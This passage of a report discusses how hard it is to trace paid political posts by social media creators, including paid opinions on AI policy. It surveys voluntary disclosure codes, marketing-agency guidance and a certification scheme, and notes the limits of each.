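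A record of payment also doesn't show what the money bought. Greene says that Steyer's campaign paid for only three videos, which he labeled, and that he posted the earlier ones without payment. His contract could confirm this, but the campaign's filings can't. Investigators would need the contract, the brief and the emails to learn whether a creator could change the script, who approved the final version and whether anyone asked for secrecy. Kendall Boyle had such emails from an agency that tried to hire her, and the public knows about them because she shared them.

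Even complete records would not show what a creator believed before signing a contract, or whether an organiser's friendship influenced a fellow's opinion.

### Voluntary codes

Since outsiders see so little, several groups want creators to volunteer the information. Rynn Reed introduced Creator Congress's disclosure code out of fear that "there's going to be a race to the bottom" without standards. Columbia Journalism Review's *In creators we trust* (2026) describes a similar effort by former CNN correspondent Jessica Yellin to create a voluntary "creator constitution" that would make creators' practices visible without policing their views.

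Other groups, including Project C, which supports independent journalists, and the nonprofit Trusting News, help creators write their own standards. Trusting News' *Help us build ethics standards made for creators* lists political endorsements, paid partnerships, gifts, use of AI and corrections among the subjects a creator might address. Creators can fit their own standards to their work, but viewers would have to learn a different set for each creator. In a survey by the two groups, most creator journalists favoured universal standards.

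Some creators already follow strict rules without joining an organization or program. A researcher who interviewed makers of fact-based YouTube videos found that they shared norms about checking facts, correcting errors, showing sources and disclosing sponsors, according to UTS (2026). These creators probably have more reason than most to protect a reputation for accuracy.

Marketing firms support disclosure too, at least in principle. People First (2026), in *Paying Creators Isn't the Problem. Hiding It Is*, compares paying a creator to paying a canvasser or a video editor. But voters can mistake a creator's paid post for a friend's opinion, which they wouldn't do with a video editor's work. Currant Social's *FEC Disclosure for Political & Advocacy Content*, guidance from another agency, lets creators decide whether to disclose but says that organisations should never pressure them not to.

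Loeb & Loeb's *What Brands, Agencies and Creators Need to Know* (2026) describes a certification scheme that goes further, requiring creators to watch training videos, pass an exam and sign a pledge to earn a seal. But the training draws on the FTC's endorsement guides and other advertising standards, which don't clearly cover a paid opinion about AI policy.

Creator Congress's code covers that opinion, which makes it more useful here than the seal. But the reported rule is about whether the creator was paid, and viewers also need to know who paid, whether the creator followed a script and how many others received the same offer. A creator may not know how many others were approached, or even who the original funder is. The sponsor or its agency does, but a code for creators doesn't bind them. Build American AI and ControlAI could each publish their briefs and the number of creators they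 hire, without waiting for a law or for the other side to go first.
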